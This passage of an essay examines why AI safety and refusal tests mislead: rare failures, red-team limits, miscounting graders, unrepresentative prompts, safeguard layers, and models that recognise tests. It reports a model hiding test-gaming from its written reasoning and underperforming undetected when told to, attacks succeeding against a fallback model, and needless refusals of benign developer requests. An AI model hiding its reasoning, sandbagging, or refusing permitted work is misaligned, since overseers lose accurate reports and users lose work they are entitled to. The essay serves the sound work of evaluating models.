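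Very rare failures hardly ever show up in a test. If an agent behaves well in all of 500 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Monitoring real use is the only practical way to find such failures, so some will happen to real users first.

### Red teams

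Human red teamers can follow up on something odd in a reply in ways nobody planned. Four private companies tested whether they could get around Astra's safeguards. OpenAI showed them which layer had blocked each attempt, so they could look for weak points far more systematically than an ordinary user.

OpenAI judged how serious a finding was by first checking how much forbidden help the method made available. It then checked how much of the model's ability remained, since a method that makes the model write broken code is of little use to an attacker. The four companies found nothing by these criteria.

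OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with developing exploits, and the company says it has put mitigations in place. Unlike outsiders, these searches had access to the model's private reasoning and to internal policies. One part of the effort also took an estimated 200,000 hours on high-end chips, not counting the computing power used by the attacking models. So a report that a red team found nothing means little unless you know what the team could see, how long it had and what it counted as a finding.

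Red teams look for failures and don't estimate how often they happen. Ten successful attacks might come from twenty attempts or a million. Red teams also usually look for only one kind of failure. A team hired to get around safeguards has no reason to report that a question about share links was blocked. A provider could hire a few ordinary web developers to use the product for a month and report every needless refusal, for a fraction of what a red team costs.

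### Graders that miscount

Keyword matching can badly overstate refusals, as it did in the Scale AI study, and the problem gets worse as models improve. If 20 of 1,000 replies are real refusals, a grader that recognises 90% of refusals and mislabels 5% of the other replies will count 18 real refusals and 49 false ones, giving a refusal rate of 6.7% instead of 2%. If a new model halves its refusals, the measured rate falls only to about 5.9%.

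Model graders understand context better, but they have their own biases and can change from one version to the next. For both kinds of grader, the remedy is for people to read a random sample of the replies, including ones the grader passed, and for the tester to publish how often these readers disagree with the grader. For threat models, some of the readers need to know security, because the typical bad answer looks fine to people who don't.

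### Prompts that don't resemble real use

Test writers tend to produce tidy requests with an obvious right answer, while real developers paste half a file, change the subject and forget to say what they want. For this reason, OpenAI bases some of its tests on real conversations. It picks difficult ones that existing models were handling badly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

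Testing on cases that old models fail also exaggerates the improvement in new ones. OpenAI used a fixed set of cyber prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of them and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to create training data. That makes the improvement more convincing, but the older models' scores are still artificially low.

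A better way to estimate everyday behaviour is to replay past conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of text conversations from ChatGPT users who allow such use, removed the last reply, had the new model write another, and labelled the results automatically. This gives estimated rates per 100,000 replies, such as 8.6 that would break the harassment policy. When OpenAI used the method on GPT-5.5, whose actual rates it already had, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

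OpenAI used the replays to count unsafe replies. The same conversations could also show how often a new model refuses real developers who ask for threat models. The tester wouldn't need to know which developers were honest, since all of them should get an answer. An outside tester can't do this because only the provider has the conversations.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where acting on that reasoning undermines what the test was meant to show.

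OpenAI measures metagaming by reading the model's written reasoning, so it misses any metagaming the model doesn't write down. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and when OpenAI told it to underperform, it could do so undetected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

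For security requests, the direction of the error is hard to predict. A model that suspects a safety test might refuse a borderline request it would normally accept, which would make it look safer and less helpful than it is. A model that suspects a helpfulness test might do the opposite. A third possibility is that a model dismisses signs that its targets are real, as happened in Anthropic's capture-the-flag incidents. Replayed conversations probably help because they contain the messy details of real use, and a large gap between a model's responses to replayed and invented requests would be a warning sign.

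### Providers that grade themselves

Most of the figures above come from companies describing their own products, and Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. These companies have published plenty of unflattering results, including the extra refusals by Sonnet 5 and Astra. But a company chooses which requests to include, what counts as a refusal and which results to put in a table, and it can train on problems that resemble its own tests without meaning to cheat.

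Outside testers can only partly solve this problem. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That left OpenAI time to fix the weak refusals SecureBio had found, but it gave SecureBio little time for slow tests, and OpenAI chose the start date. An independent group could still run the 200 pairs on a public model, and it wouldn't need special access to test threat models.

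### Testing the product that people use

OpenAI runs its main safety tests on the model without its outside filters, to make sure the model behaves well by itself. These tests can't show what happens to the invoicing developer, who gets the model and the filters together.

The difference can be large even for work unrelated to security. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the newest Fable and Mythos are still one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point gap between the previous Fable and Mythos in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters reacting to tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, an effect that testing Mythos alone would not have shown.

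Filters can also change which model answers. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards passed some questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who saw a reply would record no refusal, even though the developer might have received a weaker threat model. The fallback model also has to resist attackers. According to paddo, every successful attack in one of Anthropic's evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

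OpenAI published Astra's results on SecureBio's biology test, an example of what testing with the safeguards on can reveal. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Needless refusals rose nearly fivefold, from 1% to 4.7% of benign requests, but only doubled in OpenAI's test of the models alone. The two tests used different requests, so the safeguards may not be responsible for the difference.

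To find out whether the filters change the responses, a tester would have to send the same requests to the same model with the filters on and off. Only the provider, or someone it trusts, can do that. An outsider can still send the invoicing developer's message through an ordinary account a few hundred times, note which model replied, and have an expert read the replies.
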